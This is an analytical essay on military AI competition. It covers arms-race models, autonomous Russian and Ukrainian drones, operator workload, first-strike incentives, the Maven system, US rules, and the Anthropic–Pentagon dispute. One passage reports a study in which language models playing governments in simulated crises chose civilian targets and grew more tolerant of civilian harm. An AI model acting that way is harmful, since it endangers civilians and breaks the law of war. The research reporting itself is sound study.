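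So a Chinese reaction would show that American adoption was a mistake only if the harm from that reaction outweighed what the United States gained by arming.

### Richardson's equations

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations, which are useful here because they separate a country's reaction to its rival from its other reasons for arming:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

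dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The two countries' levels of arms are x and y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The number a is how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and b is how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The numbers m and n are the burden of each country's own arms, which discourages it from adding more. The terms g and h cover everything else that makes the countries want arms. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) calls g and h hostility, but they can also stand for ambition, fear of a third country or pressure from arms manufacturers.

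Arms levels settle if the product of the two burdens exceeds the product of the two reactions (mn > ab). If the reactions are stronger, each increase provokes a larger one and the build-up never stops. When levels settle, the first country reaches (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and its rival reaches (mh + bg)/(mn − ab).

Suppose m = n = 1 and g = h = 10. The first country then decides to compete by fielding more military AI, which raises g from 10 to 12. The rival's own motives have not changed.

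| Strength of reaction (a = b) | First country's level | Rival's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 rises to 13.1 | 11.1 rises to 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 rises to 22.7 | 20 rises to 21.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 rises to 110.5 | 100 rises to 109.5 |
| 1 or more | never settles | never settles |

The rival reacts in every row. When its reaction is weak, it adds only a tenth as much as the first country does, and few people would call that a race. At 0.9 it almost keeps up, and both sides pay for far more weapons with little change in their relative position. Almost everyone would grant that a rival reacts to some degree, so the objection needs evidence of how strongly it reacts.

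The equations also show how easily an observer could mistake parallel build-ups for reaction. In the weak case, where a = b = 0.1, suppose both countries' own motives rise from 10 to 12, perhaps because both have watched the same war. Each country's fielded AI then rises from 11.1 to 13.3. The rival's increase of 2.2 is larger than the 1.3 it added in response to the first country alone when reactions were five times as strong, but only 0.2 of it comes from the first country's decision.

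Governments respond to an earlier balance of forces because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction all take time. Faria and Martynyuk proved that when this delay passes a threshold, levels that would otherwise have settled swing up and down instead, and that the threshold is only a third of what an earlier researcher had calculated. In the example, with time measured in years, the threshold is about 1.4 years when a = b = 0.1 and just over one year when a = b = 0.5. The exact figures depend on the invented burden terms, but stronger reactions lower the threshold.

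There is some evidence that real countries behave this way. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Lewis F Richardson* reports that models of this type describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory also fits the years before the First World War, when governments expected a short war that favoured the attacker and adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another. Spending on military AI is too recent for a similar test, and it is partly secret and spread over many programmes, so any estimate of a or b has to come from weaker evidence.

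### Signs of reaction

American and Chinese forces have influenced each other, though the exchange took about two decades. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes how China began to change its military strategy in response to the United States' display of military power in the Persian Gulf in the early 1990s. Later Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, saw Russia and then China eroding America's technological lead, and developed an "offset strategy" that relied on AI and other advanced technology to restore it.

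Rivals may also react to civilian technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which Chinese military researchers consistently connected with American capabilities more broadly. This complicates the objection, because if a civilian research result can alarm a foreign military, the frontier race provokes military responses too. A country that moved its effort from frontier research to adoption would then be removing one provocation as it added another.

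The evidence that the United States reacts to its rivals is more direct. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believed during its dispute with Anthropic that it needed the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. The case for buying drones in bulk also refers to rivals' forces. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap, expendable systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces.

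The Russian evidence is thinner. Vladimir Putin's best-known remark, quoted in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), is that AI is the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind". That expresses an ambition and does not mention any American programme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states the first premise of the objection almost exactly, and adds that China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as their target for major military automation. A target date shows what a government intends, but the government could have chosen it for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

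Official statements probably exaggerate how much countries react to their rivals, because anyone asking for a larger defence budget has a reason to mention what a rival is doing. This applies in Beijing and Moscow as much as in Washington.

Some of what looks like reaction to a rival is also imitation. An American company copied Iran's Shahed drone because the design was cheap and had worked in combat. A country doesn't have to feel threatened by a weapon to copy it. This matters for the adoption strategy because imitation depends on visible success, and foreign armed forces can learn far more from AI that helps strike 13,000 targets in a war than from AI software used in a Pentagon office.

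### Causes that would operate anyway

The war in Ukraine has provided such examples since well before the current American build-up. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last stage of an attack. They also report that a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has cut development times from years to months. As drones proved effective there, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, drone defences, and command-and-control software.

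China can learn about fielding military AI from countries other than the United States. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, develop systems together and coordinate purchases. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. All four governments would still have the practical knowledge they gain from this network if the United States held back from fielding military AI.

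The war with Iran also gave other countries a reason to buy drones and drone defences. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region in 39 days. Iranian attacks also destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. A Gulf state that wants drones and drone defences after that is reacting to Iran, and the United States is partly doing the same.

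Commercial technology is another reason rivals field more AI, and American defence policy hardly controls it. The computer in the Lancet drone comes from an American company that sells it for civilian use. Horowitz's 2018 article left open how easily armed forces could turn commercial AI into military AI. If doing so were difficult, the leading powers would gain more from moving first, and countries that failed to adapt would lose more. The drones in Ukraine suggest that at least simple forms of autonomy are easy to adapt, so a country can obtain them whether or not the Pentagon buys them.

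China's modernisation plans are harder to classify. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats integration as the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese military's name for its programme to build AI into its forces. China aims to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. The programme isn't set in response to each American budget, so most of it would continue if the United States bought fewer drones next year. But because the goal is defined relative to the US military, a stronger US military would raise it. In Richardson's equations, the plan belongs partly in the term for China's own motives and partly in the term for its reaction to the United States.

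Together, these causes make it likely that China and Russia would field much more military AI over the next several years even if the United States fielded less. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter therefore overstated the influence of a single government's decision. American adoption still seems to make rivals move somewhat faster and copy the uses that succeed. How much faster is uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues are similarly cautious about the influence of the war in Ukraine, since much of today's investment may owe little to any particular war.

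### Whether numbers will matter more

How strongly a country reacts to a rival's buildup can change with technology. If wars come to depend on who has more drones, a country has reason to expand its drone production when a rival does. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examined whether numbers will matter more in war, along with three other questions about hiding forces, commanding them and defending computer networks. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers.

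ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the reasoning with an imaginary air battle between 300 excellent aircraft and 950 cheap ones. The better aircraft are nine times as lethal, roughly the advantage Germany's first jet fighter had over the American P-51 in 1945. The RAND analysts think this is about as large an advantage as any side can achieve against a capable opponent. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The better force scores 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap one scores 950², or 902,500, and wins with about 300 aircraft left.

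Because this formula squares the number of aircraft, three times as many can offset nine times the quality. Winning this way used to be expensive. It saves money only if each cheap aircraft costs less than a third as much as a better one, and even simple crewed fighters need pilots, training and life support. AI could remove those costs. ScienceBlog cites an estimate that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 of the cheap aircraft cost about as much as 200 of the expensive ones. With equal budgets, the better aircraft would have to be more than 22 times as lethal to win.

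This calculation is simplified because the square law assumes that every aircraft on each side can join the fight, and it leaves out the problem of getting 950 of them there with enough fuel. Uncrewed designs could also make the best aircraft cheaper. The RAND report calls its assessment preliminary and, as Kempkey and colleagues note, expects sophisticated weapons to keep a role. It concludes that AI may make quantity more cost-effective, a more modest claim than ScienceBlog's headline.

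Even the modest claim would strengthen the incentive to outproduce a rival, but how strongly the rival responds depends on which country it is. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so each additional drone is probably less of a burden to it than to the United States. In the example with a = b = 0.5, halving the rival's burden term from 1 to 0.5 means that the same American increase adds 4 to the rival's level instead of 1.3. An American strategy based on huge numbers of cheap drones would therefore encourage China to respond with the kind of production it does best. This effect would be weaker if the drones were better at defending than attacking, because China could then offset American purchases with fewer of its own.

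### What restraint could change

Advocates of adopting military AI reply that holding back would not stop others from fielding it. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems faster, find countermeasures sooner and manufacture more, any American superiority will be brief and erode as a war goes on. It recommends faster buying and controlled battlefield experiments with allies, along with ethical checks.

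Theory also gives reason to doubt that restraint would reassure a rival. Minor disarmament proves little about a state's intentions, but disarming enough to be convincing may put it in danger. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Military AI doesn't meet the first requirement, since the same drone and much of the same software serve both purposes. China would therefore have trouble verifying American restraint even if it were real.

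Critics can accept all this and still think that a leading power affects the pace of arming. Richardson's equations support both sides. If the first country's own motives for arming fell from 10 to zero, a strongly reacting rival would reduce its level from 20 to 13.3, and a weakly reacting one would go from 11.1 to 10.1. Neither rival stops arming, but the strongly reacting one ends up with a third fewer weapons, which would be a large benefit if the weapons are as dangerous as critics think.

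A leading power can also affect norms, which the equations leave out. Kempkey and colleagues argue that when states use autonomous weapons in wars where no agreed rules restrain them, their use comes to seem normal and later limits become harder to defend. If the United States used weapons that select their own targets, it could not easily object to China using similar ones. This argument seems to apply more to how armed forces use AI than to how much of it they buy. A Chinese general might well cite American practice when deciding whether to let a drone attack without approval, but he wouldn't need an American precedent to want more drones.

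A country can hold back more safely if it could catch up quickly. Jervis recalls that some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Waiting is riskier for the United States with drones than those opponents believed it was with the hydrogen bomb, because although the copied Shahed reached combat quickly, the United States could not quickly replace Chinese parts in a war.

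This favours preparing to produce drones over stockpiling them. Factories, secure supplies of components and defences against drones would make waiting safer, and they should alarm a rival less than a large force of attack drones that choose their own targets. They could still cause some alarm, because good defences let a country attack others at less risk to itself. But the adoption strategy can include very different purchases, and rivals have more reason to respond to some than to others.

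## Does competition push people out of decisions to use force?

A country can field a great deal of military AI and still have people decide on each attack. Part of the second premise of the substitution objection is that competition makes this hard to sustain, because forces that keep people involved will lose to forces that don't. Jamming, the sheer number of drones and the advantage of firing first could each put forces that keep people involved at a disadvantage. Competition may also tempt armed forces to field weapons before they finish testing them. And if software recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, people can lose control of decisions that are still officially theirs.

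### When jamming cuts the link

The pilot of an attack drone needs a radio link to see through its camera and steer it. An enemy can jam that link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, often in the last stretch of the flight. The simplest remedy is for the pilot to pick a target while the link still works and let software steer the rest of the way, so a person still chooses the target. This fails if the jamming starts before the pilot has found a target. The drone must then find one on its own or be wasted.

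In 2026 Russia tried several fixes for the drones it sent over Kyiv. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported in October that some Russian drones could navigate by stored images of the terrain instead of satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described, the same month, long-range drones with cameras and a mesh network, in which drones relay radio signals to one another. Neither change took the choice of target away from people, because stored images only help a drone work out where it is, and a camera with a radio link gives an operator more control than fixed coordinates do.

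By December Ukraine could also block radio control over the capital. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote on 2 December that one set of jammers over Kyiv now stopped Shahed drones from using satellite navigation and another stopped operators from controlling them by radio. Russia was therefore hitting the city "practically 'at random'" with drones that guided themselves, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Beskrestnov said the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target for as long as it has fuel, while another makes it strike wherever it is, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10*, reported 59 people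 injured on 2 December. The casualty figures cover the whole attack, not just the drones that guided themselves.

The best-documented case is the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, lists the evidence that the drone chose its own final target. It had no antenna for contacting an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The software was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the types of target the drone could recognise. Nvidia does not sell that computer in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times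 reporters photographed Nvidia computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, but not in the one that killed the three civilians.

The missing antenna is a bad sign for human oversight, because nobody can call the drone back even where there is no jamming. When software takes over only after jamming, the operator stays in charge until then. But once a drone can fly its mission without an operator, designers have a reason to leave out the radio, which adds cost and emits signals that help the defender find the drone.

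This kind of targeting seems to have spread quickly. In August, Meduza reported that the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. By early December, the Financial Times was reporting that Russia increasingly attacked Kyiv with drones that detect targets themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that their guidance systems run on simple computers that cost about $100. Ukraine is under the same pressure and is testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of August, nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

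Jamming explains only part of what happened in Kyiv. Russia could have programmed lost drones to crash in fields, but it chose software that makes them hit something in the city. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a testing range for AI guidance. He estimates it sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Jamming gave Russia a reason to do without operators, but a government that cared more about civilians would have found it harder to do so. Armies also have other ways to counter jamming, such as the fibre-optic cables both sides use near the front, although no cable could reach a city hundreds of kilometres away.

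### More drones than people can supervise

A group of 100 drones searching for vehicles, each finding a possible target every ten minutes, would require 600 decisions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to look at the picture and decide, every hour of searching creates five hours of work, which takes five operators. A single operator would have six seconds for each decision.

In practice, five operators would be too few, because targets don't appear at regular intervals. A convoy may set off 20 alerts in a minute, and operators with no spare time never clear the backlog. If alerts arrive at random and decision times are exponentially distributed with an average of 30 seconds, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 18 seconds with six operators and about 5 seconds with seven.

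Most drones in Ukraine still need at least one pilot each. With seven operators for every 100 drones, an army whose drones flew and searched alone but needed a person's approval for each attack would already need at least 93 fewer people. Letting the drones attack without approval would free only the other seven. A shortage of people is therefore a good reason to let drones search alone, but a much weaker one to let them attack alone.

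This conclusion depends heavily on each decision taking 30 seconds. Working out whether a van is carrying soldiers or a family could take much longer. At five minutes per decision, the same 100 drones would need at least 50 operators, and 10,000 drones would need 5,000. The drones would also have to send a great deal of video by radio, which the enemy would try to jam.

An army in that position will probably approve attacks in bulk, with one decision for "any tank in this valley before noon" instead of one per tank. If the valley is small and has few civilians in it, the commander who approves the order still exercises real control. The operators in Zaporizhzhia also decided in advance, but their decision covered a type of object common in cities, at a place where people were likely to be.

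### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment. Each can fire every ten seconds, starting ten seconds after detection, and each shot has a one-in-three chance of destroying the other battery. One fires automatically, while the other waits a further 30 seconds for a person to approve its first shot. The automatic battery can fire three times before the slower one is ready, so the slower one has only about a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) of surviving long enough to fire, however good the person's judgement is.

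*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that, given the limits of AI in 2021, people and machines would make the best decisions together, but that competition may still exclude people because machines are faster. Scharre compares this with financial markets, where programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden price swings. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Rival armies have no regulator to impose such a pause in a crisis.

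The example of the two batteries applies only when both sides can shoot. If the target is a bridge, which can't fire back or move, an attacker loses little by waiting an hour for approval. Speed matters most in defending against incoming missiles and drones, where armed forces accepted automation decades ago. Scharre says this automation is used for local defence of ships, bases and vehicles, and thinks extending it to broader areas of war would be a significant change.

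Faster attackers could encourage such an extension. Jet-powered drones leave defenders less time than propeller-driven ones, and both sides in Ukraine are already deploying interceptors with autonomous AI, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. But an interceptor that rams other drones in the air is much less dangerous to civilians than a drone that searches a city for something to hit. So the need for speed is greatest where autonomy does comparatively little damage to human oversight of killing. Fighting at the front is a harder case, because the people and vehicles there can shoot back, move and hide.

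### Shortcuts in testing

Competition can also reduce human control by putting weapons into service before anyone knows how they will behave. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. A rotor that descends too fast can sink into its own turbulent air and lose lift, a hazard called vortex ring state. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. Vortex ring state then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 people, and the Pentagon continued the programme.

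The case is good evidence that an armed force will skip tests even when its own people are on board. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not fear that a rival would build a similar aircraft first. A race would add to the pressure that already exists in peacetime. Scharre also points out that armed forces are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020. They might therefore accept an unreliable weapon if it seemed useful enough.

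AI is harder to test than the Osprey's rotors. The Osprey's engineers knew about the vortex ring state and had planned tests for it, but engineers often don't know in advance which images will confuse a neural network, and the enemy will look for those images and use them. In 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, doubted that existing methods for validating software would work on neural networks. Networks have improved enormously since then, but an enemy can still adapt during a war in ways that earlier tests didn't cover.

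Pentagon leaders have recently put more weight on speed. The department had already made deep cuts to its testing office's staff when Hegseth praised Elon Musk's working method in January 2026: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell." Some requirements probably should be deleted, but a department with fewer testers will be worse at identifying which ones.

### When approval becomes a formality

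A commander can use a decision support system and still have a person approve every strike, because the system itself doesn't attack anything. The most important one in the US military is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. It combines data from many sensors, detects possible threats and helps commanders and their staff coordinate attacks. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that US Central Command used it in the war with Iran.

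Accounts of the results in 2026 differ in emphasis. The Lowy Institute's article credits Maven with speeding up targeting decisions tenfold without any loss of analytical judgement. Steckler agrees that such systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but says this did not bring strategic success. The tenfold figure is easier to believe than the claim about judgement, because speed can be timed, while checking judgement would require someone to review the recommendations and find out which were wrong.

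Approval can become a formality even if everybody follows the rules. Suppose a staff receives 100 recommendations a day and 90% are right. A better tool then raises the number to 5,000 a day, the rate an intelligence official has attributed to Maven, and 98% are right. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the number of mistakes has risen from ten a day to 100. A reviewer who used to find a mistake in every ten recommendations now finds one in every 50, so checking seems less worthwhile. Reviewing all 5,000 at five minutes each would take 52 people a full eight-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, six people could do it, which gives a busy headquarters an obvious reason to shorten the reviews.

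These error rates are invented, and 5,000 a day is how many targets Maven can process, not how many were struck. The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the whole war, which Maven could process in less than three days at that rate. Either Maven rarely ran at full capacity or something, perhaps human review, removed most of the candidates. The total therefore doesn't show that officers approved whatever the software suggested, but it does show that there were enough strikes for the time spent on each to matter.

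The kind of help the software gives also matters. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that only collect and display information from those that suggest what to do with it, and places Maven in the second group. A commander who receives three proposed attacks, instead of having to think of options from a map, may never consider a fourth or ask whether to attack at all.

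Drinkall also tested what language models would propose without human review. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played governments in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose civilian targets, in breach of the law of war. Llama chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' tolerance of civilian harm also rose during the crises, from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models are now old and nobody had adapted them for military use, so these results are weak evidence about the software that armed forces use today. The difference between the models is more useful, because it suggests that if an officer merely signs off on recommendations, the number of civilians killed would depend on which company supplied the model.

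### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09 sets the main American limits on autonomous weapons. The version the Pentagon issued in January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

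Under these rules, a drone over Ukraine that loses its link and continues to a target its pilot had chosen would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review, while one that starts looking for a new target would be autonomous and need that review. A drone that strikes wherever it is when jammers confuse it could hardly meet the requirement to stop or ask for instructions.

The directive has three weaknesses as a defence against competitive pressure. The waiver is available in an urgent war, when that pressure is strongest. The directive is also a department policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress, though Horowitz and Kahn were still citing it in October 2026 as the source of the Pentagon's term for these weapons. Finally, its review process applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a decision support system such as Maven, however much that system influences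 who is killed.

Congress could make some limits more durable by putting them into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on how the Pentagon may use AI and autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn cite the draft as an example of misunderstanding about these weapons affecting policy. They reasonably object that a rule based on a crude label could restrict a ship's gun but leave a more dangerous drone unrestricted. But their preferred alternative, judging weapons by how much discretion they have, would also need detailed rules if Congress wanted to enforce it.

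### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose its own limits on military use of its Claude models. It had supplied them to the intelligence agencies and to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

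Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

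Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons but did not call for a ban. The *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* defines them as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and said even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he argued that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make it more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

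The Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon system", is broader and covers a ship's gun even when a crew is standing by to switch it off. Anthropic's definition arguably excludes that gun, because with a crew supervising it, people are not "entirely" out of the loop. Horowitz and Kahn think this difference contributed to the rupture. An official who heard "no autonomous weapons" could reasonably have thought it included defences the Navy has relied on since the 1980s.

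But a shared definition would not have settled who gets to set the limits. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's argument that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This argument is serious because voters in a democracy can hold a government, but not a software company, to account for how it fights. An army also can't base its plans on a tool if its maker might object to a particular use in the middle of a war. Anthropic's reply is strong too, because a company that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't resolve this problem, since an unreliable weapon can still be lawful.

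On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under a 2018 law on procurement security. The ruling concerned the department's powers as a buyer and did not settle whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

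Anthropic's prohibition on fully autonomous weapons may have covered little that the Pentagon wanted to do soon. Horowitz and Kahn say it is not yet clear how large language models would add value on board a weapon. Claude's known contribution to targeting was in Maven, a decision support system in which people still approved the strikes. This use falls outside Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, even if people approve the strikes hastily. So the argument over autonomous weapons did not address how Claude was already influencing attacks.

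The outcome does show how little one supplier can do to preserve human oversight. The Pentagon had also signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in mid-2025, as Drinkall records, so it had other companies to turn to. An industry-wide limit would be harder to get around, but the companies also compete with each other, and each could gain business by agreeing to work without it.

### Why commanders might keep people involved

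Advocates of adoption think these pressures are weaker than they look, because an armed force that fields unreliable weapons hurts itself. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may destroy a friendly one, or waste a munition and reveal where its unit is hiding. Scharre, though worried about competition, agrees that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment and often accept bulkier or less convenient designs to get it. Steckler thinks trust will decide how widely armed forces use AI. Soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust, so a government that skips testing may end up with less usable AI than a more careful rival.

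The advocates can also argue that a person is not always the better judge. Someone who has six seconds per decision, didn't sleep the night before and has lost friends in the fighting will make mistakes that software would not. The Lowy Institute's article, in setting out the case for autonomous weapons, notes that machines don't get tired or seek revenge. In Ukraine, AI guidance made drones several times more likely to reach their targets, so an attacker needed fewer of them and fewer went astray. Software that keeps a jammed drone on the pilot's chosen target is also better for civilians than letting the drone fall on whatever is below it.

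This is a good argument for terminal guidance, where a person has already made the most important decision, but a less convincing one for weapons that choose their own targets. Recognising a propane tank is much easier than judging whether the people near it make the attack wrong, and a machine may be excellent at the first without being designed to do the second. Even a hurried person can refuse to attack, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

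The argument from self-interest also depends on who suffers when a weapon fails. The American captain who delayed an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis had his own crew to protect. The Russians who launched drones at Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv ran no comparable risk, because a drone that hit the wrong building there killed Ukrainians. Commanders are likely to insist on predictable weapons near their own troops, but much less likely to when the weapons are cheap, the targets are far away and the people nearby are on the enemy's side.

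## Would faster weapons make a crisis more likely to become a war?

Even if people keep control of every decision to fire, faster weapons can change what they decide. A government that expects to lose most of its forces in a surprise attack has a reason to attack first, and one with only minutes to check a warning is more likely to act on a false alarm. If people have given up that control, two governments' weapons could also react to each other and start a fight that neither government wanted.

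The same weapons can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another. Thousands of cheap drones spread over a wide area are hard to destroy in a single attack, which makes a surprise attack less attractive. But having so many drones also creates more chances for a machine to make a mistake.

### The incentive to strike first

Suppose a government in a crisis can strike now or wait. If it strikes, it starts a war and suffers losses of F. If it waits and the rival attacks, it suffers larger losses, S. If it waits and the rival doesn't attack, the crisis passes without losses. When the chance of an attack is p, the average loss from waiting is p × S, so striking has the lower expected loss if p is greater than F/S.

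| Forces on both sides (S = 100) | Cost of striking first (F) | Striking pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | 60 | 60% |
| Autonomous weapons that can destroy much of the rival's force at once | 40 | 40% |
| Dispersed cheap drones that mostly survive a first blow | 90 | 90% |

In the last row, the attacker gains little by going first because most of the rival's drones survive and hit back. The threshold depends on the size of F relative to S. If autonomous weapons lowered F to 40 but better defences lowered S to 60, the threshold would be 67%, slightly higher than with existing weapons.

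Each government also knows that its rival is doing a similar calculation. If both thresholds fall from 60% to 40%, each government has more reason to expect an attack, which makes it more willing to attack first. This can lead to a war that both governments would rather avoid. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses "strategic stability" for the opposite situation, in which neither side feels pressure to strike early and a war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it.

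Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to make attacking first more attractive. The attacker risks few soldiers, the weapons are cheap enough to lose, and a swarm can overwhelm defences by attacking from many directions at once. They cite the Pentagon's 2016 demonstration of a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which are small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone of this size can carry a few hundred grams at most, but that could be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna.

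The argument is strongest for targets like these, which are few and hard to replace. It is weaker if the rival has a swarm of its own, because an attacker would struggle to destroy many scattered drones. Altmann and Sauer think the danger of escalation is greatest when both sides have autonomous weapons, but that is also when the third row of the table could apply.

Horowitz took a more cautious view in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), speed could encourage first strikes, but an attacker also has to worry about whether its own weapons will work and how the enemy's programs will respond. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacking swarm fails and leaves the attacker as badly off as if the rival had struck first. The average loss from striking is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100, or 58, which puts the threshold almost back where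 it was before autonomy.

But governments act on how reliable they believe their weapons are. In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it after it has improved. A government that wrongly thought its swarm had only a 5% chance of failing would put the threshold at 43%. It might start a war it would have avoided if it had known the true odds.

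Faster weapons also affect p, because they leave a government less time to check a warning. Suppose that on a tense day there is a 1% chance of an attack. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, an attack is only 50% likely. A government with a threshold of 60% waits, but one with a threshold of 40% strikes, and half the time it starts a war with a country that was not attacking.

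A second warning system, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave little doubt about whether the alarm was real. The chance of an attack rises to 99% if the second system also sounds and falls to 1% if it doesn't. Weapons that arrive before anyone can check the second system remove this protection, even if a person makes the final decision.

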